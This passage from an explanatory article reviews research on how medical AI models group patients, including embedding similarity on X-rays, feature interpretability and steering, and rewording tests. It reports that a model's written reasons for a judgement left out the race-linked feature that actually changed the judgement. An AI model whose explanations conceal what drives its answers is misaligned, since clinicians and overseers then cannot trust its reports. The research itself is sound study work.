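The models' groupings of chest X-rays overlapped a little with each other, even if they didn't match the radiologist's. On average, two public models shared 9.1% of an X-ray's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 3.6% for a public model and an untrained network with random settings. The overlap was highest on tissue slides, at 30.0%.

Models agreed more on some X-rays than on others, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues examined what the X-rays with more agreement had in common. The dataset an X-ray came from accounted for 48% of the variation in agreement, the view (the direction of the beam through the chest) for 36%, and the 14 findings for 10%. These figures overlap because hospitals differ in the views they use and the patients they see. After accounting for the other factors, the dataset explained a further 13.8 percentage points of the variation and the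 findings 0.7.

The highest agreement, 33.4%, was on a Vietnamese collection of children's X-rays, which supplied only 38 of the 2,500 images. If two models only grouped these X-rays together and picked each one's 10 neighbours at random from the other 37, they would share 27% of the neighbours on average. Most of the agreement could therefore come from detecting that the patient is a child. The embeddings also contain information about the equipment. In a separate American collection, a simple classifier used them to identify the scanner's manufacturer from 15 options with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for always choosing the most common one.

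To study how the models arrange the findings themselves, the researchers combined the 18 models into one consensus arrangement, averaged the positions of all X-rays with a given finding, and measured the distances between the 14 averages. They again used representational similarity analysis, this time comparing the distances with two reference tables instead of a clinician's judgements. The distances correlated at 0.713 with how often two findings occur in the same patient. Some of this correlation is automatic because findings that share X-rays have similar averages, but shuffling the labels between X-rays gave only 0.175. The distances correlated at 0.085 with the ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, compared with 0.055 after shuffling.

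Doctors' illness scripts also include which features tend to occur together, so this result doesn't prove that the models lack medical understanding. A radiologist who sees fluid around a lung, for example, looks for collapse beside it. ICD-10 exists for statistics and billing, and the study doesn't show that radiologists arrange X-rays by it. The result becomes worrying when a patient has only one of two findings that usually occur together, because a model that places the findings close together for that reason may handle that patient badly.

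Agreement between models also depended heavily on how they learned. If many concepts fit the same labels, networks trained on those labels should end up with different neighbours. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested this by training small networks on 121,135 chest X-rays from the same starting settings, changing only the random seed, which controls chance events such as the order of the images. Two networks that learned to predict 13 labelled findings shared only 6.2% of their nearest neighbours, compared with 65.3% for two that learned to match X-rays with their written reports. Both kinds were reasonably accurate, with average AUROCs of 0.797 and 0.825 respectively.

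The likely reason is that 13 labels constrain only the parts of the embedding that separate the findings and leave the rest free to vary, whereas matching whole reports constrains where every image lies relative to the others. The researchers didn't test this explanation in the trained networks, and they used only three seeds per method. In the larger networks for tissue slides, the differences between methods were too small to meet the standard they had set in advance. For chest X-rays, though, the gap was large in every version of the experiment, and chance largely determined which patients the networks trained on labels alone represented as similar.

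### Readable information and organising information

It is surprising that the embeddings did not group patients who shared a finding, because the paper also showed that they contained information about the findings. Simple probes fitted on the 18 models' embeddings detected the 14 findings with average AUROCs between 0.725 and 0.794, even in models that had never trained on chest X-rays.

Suppose a model's embedding of a chest X-ray consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the X-ray shows fluid around the lung and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 3 if the X-ray was taken at the bedside and 0 if the patient was standing. Anna has fluid and was standing, so her embedding is (1, 0). Ben has fluid and was in bed, so his is (1, 3). Carl has no fluid and was standing, so his is (0, 0). Anna is 3 units from Ben and 1 unit from Carl. A probe that reads the first number detects the fluid perfectly,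 but Anna's nearest neighbour is Carl, whereas a radiologist would judge her X-ray to be more like Ben's.

A probe trained on a model's embeddings can detect a finding while ignoring everything else in the image. The distance between two embeddings, however, includes every difference the model encodes between the images. Embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, and a disease may affect only a few of them, so it may have little influence on which cases are close together. A model may therefore classify cases as a clinician does, even if the cases closest together in its embeddings are not the ones the clinician would judge most similar.

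Training a network on labelled findings doesn't automatically make its similarity judgements match a radiologist's. Seven of the networks trained on labels agreed with the radiologist on only 44.2% to 52.2% of the 276 triplets that contained none of their training patients. Researchers could try weighting the embedding to fit clinicians' choices, but they would need many more than 300 triplets to fit hundreds of weights and test the result on new cases.

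Information that a classifier can read from an embedding also carries over between models better than neighbours do. The researchers fitted a *linear mapping*, a fixed set of weighted sums that turns a new model's embedding into an approximation of the old model's. Fitting it requires X-rays but no labels. When the mapping was fitted on 4,096 X-rays, classifiers built for the old model kept an average of 98.7% of their AUROC on the new one. This percentage somewhat overstates the method's success, because a classifier performing at chance would still score 0.5, which is about 65% of an AUROC of 0.77. Without any mapping, transferred classifiers fell to 0.506. The mapping still shows that models with quite different neighbours can hold much of the same information about findings.

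### Similarity in medical text

It is easier to compare models with people on words than on X-rays, because people can rate pairs of terms quickly. The University of Minnesota's benchmark contains 566 pairs of medical concepts that human raters scored for similarity. Ahmed, Wu and Botev (2025) tested several kinds of embedding on it in *Evaluating Embedding Frameworks for Scientific Domain*. The best was Word2Vec, an old method that gives each word one fixed embedding, trained here on scientific abstracts. It correlated at 0.50 with the human ratings, excluding 189 pairs that contained a word missing from its vocabulary. More modern models did poorly, probably because they derive a word's meaning from the surrounding text, and these terms had none. On whole clinical sentences, the best correlation was 0.76. A low score on isolated terms is therefore fairly weak evidence of how a language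 model represents a symptom in a patient's full account.

A model's embedding of a disease's name can be an especially poor match for its embeddings of the disease's symptoms. *Utility of word embeddings from large language models in medical diagnosis* took symptoms of five diseases that are hard to diagnose in children and tested whether each symptom's embedding was closest to the right disease. Accuracy was mostly between 0% and 3% when the embedding of the disease's name represented the disease, but between 80% and 100% when the average embedding of its symptoms did. The second method had an advantage, since the average apparently included the symptom being tested. The names were also unusually unhelpful, because two of them, CHARGE and POEMS, are acronyms that spell ordinary words. Still, a name's embedding may be far from those of the symptoms, which is a problem for anyone who searches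 a database of symptoms by typing in a diagnosis.

Text models can also differ in which symptoms they rate as alike. Shamsi, Hussain and Zaman (2026), in *A multi-layer similarity approach for analyzing ADHD symptomology and assessment methods*, looked for redundancy among the 18 DSM-5 symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. They used two *encoders*, models that turn text into embeddings, one biomedical and one general. The encoders' similarity scores correlated at only 0.54 for the nine symptoms of inattention and 0.63 for the nine of hyperactivity and impulsivity. Among the hyperactivity symptoms, the two encoders flagged entirely different pairs as most alike.

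Without clinicians' ratings, we cannot tell which encoder was more accurate. Shamsi and colleagues kept the biomedical encoder because they judged it closer to the distinctions clinicians draw. Its similarities correlated at 0.96 with human judgements on a benchmark of general sentences, but its developers had fine-tuned it on that sort of task. It also gave a fairly high similarity, 0.63, to making careless mistakes and failing to finish tasks, although Shamsi and colleagues attribute the mistakes to lapses of attention and the unfinished tasks to problems with working memory. Similar wording is weak evidence that one symptom could replace another in a diagnosis.

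Negation is the most obvious way that similarly worded statements can differ in meaning. "No evidence of tumour" differs from "Evidence of tumour" by one word but means the opposite. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that embedding similarity mostly reflects topic and largely leaves out negation, so an encoder may place a statement close to its opposite. A triplet can be used to check whether a particular encoder places "No evidence of tumour" closer to "Evidence of tumour" than to "The scan shows no cancer".

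This affects evaluation as well as search. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, used cosine similarity to grade free-text answers that language models had extracted from medical reports. If the encoder used for grading is insensitive to negation, "no tumour" could score highly even when the correct answer is "tumour". They graded yes-or-no questions by accuracy, which avoids this problem where it would matter most.

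Developers can change what an encoder treats as similar. *Intelligent Word Embeddings of Free-Text Radiology Reports* (2017) marked negated terms as separate words before training, and the similarity between "hemorrhage" and its negated form was −0.074. In *QureRadEmbed* (2026), Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues at the company Qure.ai started with a general text encoder that was barely better than guessing on triplets about the size of an abnormality (52.1%) and not much better on left versus right (66.1%). After training on millions of graded pairs and triplets, the encoder ordered 99.6% of synthetic triplets correctly across ten attributes.

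The "correct" order came from a rule written by the company's researchers, in which presence and size count two and a half times as much as the side of the body. Clinicians might choose other weights, and a surgeon would presumably give the side much more weight. On a separate test of how well a score tracks radiologists' judgements of errors in reports, the new encoder's rank correlation was 0.336, compared with 0.445 for a slower method that uses a language model to find and explain the errors. Training can evidently organise an embedding by clinical details, but whether the resulting similarities match clinicians' own depends on whose judgements are used as training targets.

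### Replacing one model with another

Hospitals and manufacturers regularly face a practical version of these questions because the models in their software keep changing. The 18 public models in the X-ray study all appeared between 2020 and 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer specify a replacement model in advance, along with the protocol for validating it.

Low neighbour overlap matters most for software that retrieves similar past patients. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues cite evidence that such retrieval made radiologists more accurate at diagnosing scarring and inflammatory lung diseases on CT scans. If the software uses a chest X-ray network trained on labels, retraining that network with a different random seed would replace, on average, more than nine of the ten patients shown, even if its measured accuracy barely changed. The overlap would be even smaller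 in an archive of more than 2,500 images. A doctor who had learned when to trust the old results would have to learn this again for the new ones.

Developers can reduce this instability by changing the training method. Two networks that learned by recognising altered versions of the same X-ray shared 78.0% of their neighbours when they trained with the same seed on different patients, and 59.4% when they trained with different seeds on the same patients. However, this method produced the least accurate chest networks of the five methods that the researchers compared.

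A classifier is easier to transfer than a list of neighbours, but averages can hide losses in particular details. In a German collection of bedside X-rays, the average AUROC of classifiers that told left-sided from right-sided findings fell from 0.730 to 0.705 after mapping. The mapped classifiers matched or beat a newly trained one in only 386 of 918 cases. Mistaking the side can lead a doctor to drain the wrong half of the chest, so a replacement should have to pass a separate test of telling left from right.

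A hospital could compare the old and new models on unlabelled images to learn whether an image's nearest neighbours will change, but it would need its own clinicians' judgements to tell whether the change is an improvement. About 200 triplets would give it an 80% chance of detecting better-than-chance agreement between the model and a clinician if their true rate of agreement is 60%, provided that the hospital picks triplets on which its clinicians agree with one another.

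## What interpretability studies find inside medical models

Triplets and neighbour lists show how a model arranges patients, but not how it uses a patient's symptoms to reach an answer. Interpretability researchers try to find that out by examining the model's internal activity. They mostly study *features*, which are directions or units inside a model that become active for a recognisable kind of input, such as mentions of high blood pressure. If a model has a feature for a disease and its answers depend on that feature, researchers can check whether the model draws the same inferences from the disease as a clinician does.

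### From symptoms to the next question

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, applied a new tracing method to diagnosis. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the features active as the model processes one prompt, with arrows showing how strongly each feature promotes or suppresses other features and the answer.

The main medical example in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" was a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that is now several generations old, had to name the one other symptom worth asking about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication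 of pregnancy that raises blood pressure and can damage the liver and kidneys.

Features that respond to the word "preeclampsia" were active even though the prompt didn't mention it. According to the graph, features for the woman's pregnancy and symptoms activated them, with pregnancy contributing most, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activated features for visual problems and for protein in the urine, which led to the two answers. Her symptoms also activated features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, the main alternative explanation.

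The researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features to check that the answer depended on the unnamed diagnosis. The features for the other symptoms of preeclampsia switched off too, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease.

A correlation could not have shown that the answer depended on the preeclampsia features, because they might be active whenever a text describes such a patient and still play no part in the answer. If researchers change only the feature and the answer changes, then the answer depended on that feature, at least for that prompt. The new answer also matters, because suppressing almost anything hard enough can spoil an answer. Here, the output changed to a sensible question about the rival diagnosis.

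The intervention doesn't prove that the feature is labeled correctly. The researchers had grouped together features that respond to the word "preeclampsia", to its symptoms and to any discussion of it, and they chose the label for the group. Failed interventions are also hard to interpret, because a model may reach the same answer in another way. In other experiments with the same model, the researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get an effect, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

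Still, the sequence looks a lot like a doctor using an illness script. For this patient, the model made at least one of the inferences an obstetrician would make, using the diagnosis as an intermediate step.

The researchers' other cases match clinical reasoning less closely. In one, a woman had an unusually severe headache that began at the gym that morning, and the model suggested asking about neck stiffness. Features for sudden headaches and for bleeding around the brain led to this suggestion, which makes clinical sense. But the bleeding features also helped activate features for meningitis, an unlikely diagnosis for her.

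Another prompt described a 45-year-old man with a month of growing fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model chose to ask about chest pain. His swollen ankles and breathlessness correctly activated features for heart failure. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart, also contributed to the answer, but they received only weak input from any of his symptoms. In its written explanation, the model justified the question partly by the urgency of a possible heart attack. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether concern about urgency had influenced the answer.

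They describe all of these as simple cases with textbook symptoms, and they warn against relying on a model's medical answers without human experts. Patients like those in the sepsis survey, where physicians disagreed about whether there was an infection, would be a much harder test.

### Maps of ages, diseases and drugs

*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) surveys how five language models arrange whole areas of medical knowledge, whereas attribution graphs explain one answer at a time. The researchers gave the models short sentences such as "He is 20 years old", varied the age, symptom, disease or drug, and recorded the embeddings at each *layer*, one of the successive stages in which a model processes text. They then used UMAP to compress the embeddings, which contain thousands of numbers, into a flat map.

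In Llama3.3-70B, the map of ages had a break between 17 and 18, most visibly at layer 37. At most other layers, a straight line fitted the ages almost perfectly. The sentences contained no medicine, and 18 is the age of legal adulthood in most countries, so the model may have learned the break from law and everyday life. No illness changes on an eighteenth birthday, so a model whose medical answers depended on this break might treat two nearly identical patients differently. Researchers could easily test for this by changing a patient's age from 17 to 18 in a clinical case and checking whether the answer shifts more than it does from 16 to 17.

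Marinescu and colleagues also described four diseases, including Parkinson's and the lung disease COPD, in stages from perfect health to death. In Llama, late stages of Parkinson's and COPD often lay closer to health than stages 3 and 4 did. The researchers then measured which stage lay closest to health, leaving out stage 2, so that a well-ordered model would score 3. Each model came close to this at its best layer, with scores between 3.25 and 4. Averaged over all layers, the scores were between 5.7 and 6.2, close to the 6 expected from picking at random from stages 3 to 9. The descriptions of the stages differ in wording as well as severity, which may partly explain why some stages were out of order. The researchers say that suitable prompts were hard to write.

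The flat maps may also create part of the pattern. Four equally different diseases, for example, cannot all be placed the same distance apart on a page, so the map has to make some pairs look more alike than others. UMAP prioritizes keeping close neighbours together, so its gaps and long distances are less reliable. A break or a loop on such a map therefore needs confirmation in the original embeddings.

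For drugs, Marinescu and colleagues compared two ways of grouping, by medical specialty and by mechanism of action. The difference can matter for safety. Propranolol tablets for the heart and timolol eye drops for glaucoma belong to different specialties, but both are beta blockers and both can be dangerous for someone with asthma. The researchers scored each grouping with the *silhouette*, which for a single drug is

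(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other drugs in its own group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. A drug 2 units from its own group and 3 from the next scores 0.33, and one that lies closer to another group than to its own scores below zero. The researchers compressed the embeddings to 30 dimensions for this, which distorts them less than a flat map does.

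At Llama's best layers, the average was 0.19 for specialty and 0.07 for mechanism. This is weak evidence that the model groups drugs by specialty, because the margins of error (0.13 and 0.08) overlap, and in the other four models the two scores differed by at most 0.03. All of these scores are low, so neither grouping describes well how the models arrange drugs. Medical training didn't help. MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma, scored below zero for symptoms and for diseases even at its best layers, while Llama and Qwen-32B scored between 0.16 and 0.24.

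The maps are correlational, so the researchers added an intervention called *activation patching*. In one example, the model completes a sentence about the likely cause of memory problems in a 75-year-old, for which the expected answer is dementia, and then the same sentence about a 5-year-old, for which it is epilepsy. The researchers copy one layer's output from the first run into the second and measure how far the answer moves back towards dementia:

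(patched − altered) / (original − altered)

Each term measures how strongly the model prefers "dementia" over "epilepsy" in that run. A score of 1 means that the copied layer fully restores the original answer, and 0 means that it has no effect. For drug doses, however, Qwen's best layer scored 7.33, with a margin of 12.29. A layer can't meaningfully restore seven times the original preference. The score is probably this high because the two original runs barely differed for some prompts, which makes the denominator tiny. The researchers call their dose results inconclusive. They locate most of Llama's medical knowledge in the first half of its layers but find the opposite for Qwen and GPT-OSS-120B, so a correction aimed at particular layers of one model may miss the relevant layers in another.

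### How a sparse autoencoder works

An embedding with a few hundred numbers can carry information about thousands of things, because a model can represent each one as a direction that overlaps with others. A single number in the embedding then responds to many unrelated inputs. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to separate this overlapping information. It re-expresses each embedding as a small number of active features from a long list, and people then try to name the features. Unlike concept activation vectors, which start from a concept that people supply, a sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts in advance.

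Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, use a standard version. If x is the embedding, the autoencoder computes the feature activities z and then a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The W's are tables of weights and the b's are constants, all of which the autoencoder learns. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. Training minimises

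‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a chosen constant λ times the sum of all feature activities, so it penalises unnecessary activity.

In an invented example, an embedding has two numbers and there are three features: fluid around the lung, which points in the direction (1, 0), a chest drain (0, 1) and an enlarged heart (0.6, 0.8). An X-ray with the embedding (3, 4) could be 3 units of fluid plus 4 units of drain, or 5 units of enlarged heart. Both reconstruct the embedding perfectly, but the activities add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the sparsity penalty favours the enlarged heart even if the patient really has fluid and a drain. Sparsity makes features easier for people to read, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses them.

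Other versions keep the most active features and set the rest to zero. *Glyph* (2026), which applies this approach to embeddings of scans, reports and laboratory results, notes that such autoencoders tend to split broad concepts into narrow ones. An autoencoder could have features for several types of pneumonia but none for pneumonia in general, even though clinicians use both levels.

### Features in medical images

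Renzulli and colleagues applied their autoencoder to MedCLIP, a vision-language model trained on chest X-rays and reports. The autoencoder turned each embedding of 512 numbers into 8,192 features. About 16 features were active at a time, and 30% were never active. The researchers wanted each feature to correspond to one finding, and measured this by how widely its correlations spread over the labelled classes. On average, a feature's correlations were spread as widely as if it correlated equally with about 4.8 classes, a small improvement on 5.2 for the original numbers.

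To name a feature, the researchers showed MedGemma the X-rays that activated it most and asked what they had in common. They then tested the name by giving MedGemma an equal mix of X-rays that did and didn't activate the feature and asking it to pick out the ones that fitted the name, a task where guessing would get 50% right. MedGemma scored above 70% for 21 features with different names, compared with two for the original embedding.

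Some of these names combine a disease with its treatment or with hospital equipment. One feature, which MedGemma recognised 73% of the time, is described as a severe right-sided pneumothorax (collapsed lung) with air under the skin and "multiple lines/tubes in place". If the name is right, MedCLIP may not fully separate a collapsed lung from the tubes used in its treatment, the same confusion that causes the chest drain shortcut. Researchers could settle this by suppressing the feature and checking whether MedCLIP still recognises a collapsed lung in untreated patients.

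*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) applied autoencoders to embeddings of 909,873 CT and MRI slices from two trained image models and, as a control, an untrained network with random weights. The autoencoders reconstructed some of the random embeddings about as well as the trained ones, explaining up to 91.5% of the variation, compared with 94.1% for the best trained model. But the random features were poor at recognising anatomy, with AUROCs of 0.606 to 0.651, whereas the trained models' full embeddings reached 0.907 and 0.912. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the features are meaningful, and other studies should include the same control.

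Wesp and colleagues report that ten features recovered 87.8% of the AUROC of BiomedParse, the biomedical model. As with the transferred classifiers in the X-ray study, much of that figure could be reached by guessing, and the ten features recovered about 73% of the performance above chance. The features of DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, were more coherent than those of BiomedParse. Because the scans showed normal anatomy, they found features for organs and types of scan but could not test whether either model has features for diseases.

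### Features in hospital notes

Some language models have public libraries of named features, but the names can be badly wrong for medical text. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked up features of Google's Gemma 2 models in one such library. A feature listed as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was often active on heart valve replacements. Another, supposedly about highways, responded to "bypass" and related to blood flow. Apparently, the autoencoder had either grouped uses of a word that a clinician would keep apart or learned a broader idea of replacing parts, which the library had named too narrowly.

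A cancer study trained sparse autoencoders on a billion fragments of text from 50,000 hospital notes and similarly reported that the most strongly active features in MedGemma encode the wording itself. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses features of a smaller MedGemma to study answers that flip when someone rephrases the question.

Ahsan and Wallace mainly wanted to know whether features could reveal a model's reliance on race. They took discharge summaries of Black and white patients and looked for the feature that best predicted the patient's race. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. That feature responded to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

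They then *steered* the models, which means artificially raising a feature and letting the model continue. The models read summaries of 500 hospital stays and judged whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Raising the feature increased the share of patients judged to be at risk by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising the corresponding feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models' written reasons never mentioned race. In one example, the stated reasons were stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition, so a doctor who read only the explanation could not have told what had changed the answer.

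The feature responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police as well as to race, so raising it could push the model towards "belligerent" without race playing any part. Ahsan and Wallace therefore go too far when they interpret raising it as changing only the patient's race. The experiment shows that the feature affects the answer, and a feature that ties Black patients to violence is alarming under either interpretation. To isolate race, the researchers would have to change only the race stated in the note.

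A model may use information about race even if a search finds no feature that represents it. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used steering to show that information about race affected a language model's mortgage decisions, but its sparse autoencoders identified no race-related feature. The information may have been spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have failed to isolate it. A hospital that checked only a medical model's named features could miss the same kind of bias.

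### Correcting a model through its features

Researchers who find a feature that a model shouldn't rely on can try to remove its influence. Mu and Chen (2026) did this in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, for models that read intensive-care patients' discharge notes and predict which patients will die within 30 days of leaving hospital, as about 3.7% did. Such a model can learn from a note's template and layout, which may correlate with death at one hospital without describing the patient's health.

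Mu and Chen trained autoencoders on hospital notes and had a Google language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, describe each feature and decide whether it was an artifact. The artifacts included line breaks, semicolons, tick boxes and the codes that replace names and dates in anonymised notes. Then they continued training the models with these features subtracted:

h′ = h − Σ zⱼdⱼ

Here h is the embedding of a text fragment, and the sum adds up each artifact feature's activity zⱼ times its direction dⱼ. Anything the autoencoder failed to capture stays in the embedding, so the method keeps clinical information that no feature represents.

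In one version of ClinicalBERT, a small model trained on hospital notes, the AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.858. The simpler method of deleting the artifacts from the text before training gave 0.855, but its results were uneven in other versions. AUROC improved significantly in four of the eight main comparisons with ordinary training. The average gap between predicted and actual risk shrank in seven, but was still 13 percentage points at best. None of the eight showed a significant improvement in the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that focuses on finding the few patients who die. Mu and Chen trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gains.

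In the study's most convincing result, a control comparison, performance rose when the researchers suppressed artifact features and fell when they suppressed an equal number of features that Gemini had classified as relevant to death. The benefit therefore doesn't come from suppressing features in general. However, all of the notes come from one hospital, so the method still needs to be tested at a hospital with different templates.

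Attempts to correct a finished model without retraining it have gone less well. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested such corrections on telling hazardous cases from benign ones. A probe on the internal activity of Qwen, a language model, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's answers caught only 65 hazards and missed 79. The researchers identified 3,695 features associated with hazards, but steering with them corrected none of the errors. Another steering method corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong, raising the share of hazards caught from 45% to 56%.

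The paper describes a gap of 53 percentage points between the information inside the model and the model's behavior. That figure apparently subtracts the 45% of hazards caught from the probe's AUROC, which is a different kind of measure, so the true gap may be larger or smaller. But it is clear enough that steering failed, which shows why a high-scoring probe offers little reassurance about how the model will behave.

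Steering does work on some simpler tasks. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller Gemma model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. Asking the model to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the race-linked feature reduced it to 46%. The same approach was much less successful on more realistic tasks with patient notes. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) extends steering to models that write radiology reports, and examines which type of clinical error each feature controls. Knowing this would be more useful to a hospital than a single overall score, because inventing a finding and missing one harm patients in different ways.

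### Who names the features

A correction like Mu and Chen's depends on accurate names. If Gemini labels a sign of illness as a formatting artifact, the method trains the model to ignore that sign. Several of these studies used another model both to assign the names and to check them.

| Study | Who named the features | How the study checked the names |
|---|---|---|
| Renzulli and colleagues | MedGemma | MedGemma picked out X-rays that fitted the name |
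| Wesp and colleagues | MedGemma | A separate run of MedGemma chose among five names |
| Mu and Chen | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Agreement among three runs of the same model |

In the study of CT and MRI scans, MedGemma chose the right name first for 83 of DINOv3's 100 most coherent features and 70 of BiomedParse's, compared with 20 expected from guessing. The names therefore carry information about the images. But MedGemma also named the features, so these scores measure agreement between two runs of one model. If it regularly mistook a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung, it could give a feature the wrong name and then confirm that name by repeating the mistake. Mu and Chen's three runs of Gemini agreed fairly well on which features were artifacts, with kappas between 0.75 and 0.81, but this too measures Gemini's consistency, not its accuracy.

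Mu and Chen's results give reason to doubt the feature names. They ranked features by how strongly each pushed a prediction towards or away from death, and highlighted plausible ones such as palliative care and kidney failure. But in the longer list in their appendix, the feature that pushes most strongly towards death is one that Gemini described as a "soft" abdomen with normal bowel sounds, which is a reassuring finding. Another feature that pushes towards death supposedly represents improvement. Either the names are wrong, or the model associates these findings with death in a way that no clinician would. For instance, it may have learned that doctors record abdominal examinations more fully in sicker patients.

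A third entry looks like an artifact that the method missed. Gemini described it as the presence or absence of major surgery, but its example text is only the heading "major surgical or invasive procedure", followed by a colon. A clinician who knew the hospital's template would probably have noticed this.

People can check the names given to features. *Beyond Label Attention* (2024), an earlier study of models that assign billing codes to hospital notes, used a survey in which people tried to identify what its features stood for. Features can also be sensitive to mistakes in training. The researchers had to retrain their autoencoders after finding that they had left in the meaningless filler used to pad short texts, which had produced many irrelevant features. Even without such mistakes, a name checked for one autoencoder may not apply to another, because sparse autoencoders trained on the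 same data learn different features, according to work cited in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025).

Renzulli, Wesp, Mu and their colleagues all call for experts to review their features. Reviewing all 8,192 features would be slow, but Mu and Chen's ranking would let clinicians concentrate on the few hundred that most affect predictions. A fair test would show clinicians examples of each feature without the model's name for it and ask them to name it themselves. At least two clinicians should name each feature independently, because some features may have no name that clinicians would agree on.

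## Experiments that change the wording and keep the illness

Researchers can also test a model without looking inside it or naming its features, for example with an invariance test, which rewords a case and checks whether the model's diagnosis stays the same. A cardiologist should reach the same diagnosis whether a man reports "a weight on my chest" or his notes say "retrosternal pressure", because for her both phrases describe one symptom. If the model's answer changes, its category depends partly on the words, and it will label some patients differently than she would.

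A changed answer counts against the model only if nothing but the wording has changed. Rewording can easily drop a fact, add one or double the length of the text. Many language models also give different answers to the same question asked twice. A good experiment therefore has to check that the facts are the same in both versions, account for differences in length and added detail, and measure how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

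### Checking that the facts are the same

Embedding similarity is a poor way to check that a rewording preserves the facts, because it can miss a negation. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) used three models trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. A rewording passed if at least two of the three models judged that it and the original each followed from the other. Of 2,000 rewordings of 200 exam questions, 1,776 passed, and 1,761 remained after review by two language models and a clinician. This filter may make medical models look less sensitive to wording than they are, because it could discard unusual but accurate rewordings that would also confuse a medical model.

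Alkaeed and colleagues measure instability in two ways. To estimate how often a change of wording matters, they calculate the share of rewordings that change the model's answer. They also check whether a patient's result depends on wording at all, assigning a score of 1 if any version of the question changes whether the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. If a model answers the original correctly and one of its eight rewordings incorrectly, it scores 0.125 on the first measure and 1 on the second.

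The tests covered 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Medical training did not reliably make a model's answers more consistent when the wording changed, and changes in confidence were only weakly related to changes in the answer. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. One general model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, had an average confidence of 0.90 on MedQA questions but got only 40% right. A hospital therefore can't count on a low confidence score to flag answers that depend on wording.

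### One patient in three voices

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, changed the wording much more drastically. They took 1,000 cases from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retell each in three voices. The clinical voice is ordinary medical prose. In the socioeconomic voice, patients tell their own story and mix in worries about money and work. In the cultural voice, they talk about family and tradition and describe their bodies in metaphors. An automated auditor checked that every original fact appeared in each retelling, and three physicians who reviewed 100 of the cases found no fact missing or altered.

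Twelve open models then answered the multiple-choice questions. They got 36.5% wrong when the questions were in the clinical voice and an average of 46.2% wrong when they were in the two patient voices. Every model did worse in both patient voices than in the clinical one. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the gap between voices did not shrink with size (correlation −0.06), and the largest model had the fourth-largest gap. Twelve models are too few to rule out a modest benefit of size on the gap, and the largest had only 24 billion parameters.

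One case describes a 53-year-old shopkeeper who has been irritable for eight months, is rude to customers, muddles his finances and can't find words. The correct answer is Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia. In the clinical voice he "denies" hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease. In the cultural voice he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, even though it typically causes the visual hallucinations he had just ruled out.

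Singh and colleagues conclude that the models treat the metaphor as a symptom. However, the socioeconomic version doesn't mention phantoms. The man just says that he "ain't seeing things", and the models' answers split the same way, with eight for Lewy body dementia, two for Pick's disease and one for Huntington's disease.

The vocabulary of the clinical version may be a better explanation. In the original case, the man behaves "very rudely" and has trouble with money. The clinical retelling calls these "social disinhibition" and "executive dysfunction", terms that textbooks use to describe frontotemporal dementia, so it already contained part of the diagnosis. If this is right, the models can recognise Pick's disease from its textbook description but often miss it when a patient describes the behaviour itself. Doctors have to translate patients' descriptions into clinical terms all the time.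 One case can't settle the matter, but researchers could test the idea by adding "disinhibition" to the patient's version and checking whether the answers improve.

### Other explanations for the gap

The patient versions differ from the clinical one in more than voice. They are over twice as long, most add relevant detail such as a home remedy, and about half don't give the patient's age as a number. Singh and colleagues checked whether these differences could explain the gap, which averaged 9.6 percentage points.

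The gap was almost the same for the shorter half of the retellings (9.4 points) as for the longer half (9.8 points). It was also 9.4 points when neither patient version added more than one relevant detail. Age explained a little of the gap, which fell to 8.5 points when both patient versions stated the patient's age. On the 106 questions that met the conditions on both added detail and age, the gap was 6.5 points.

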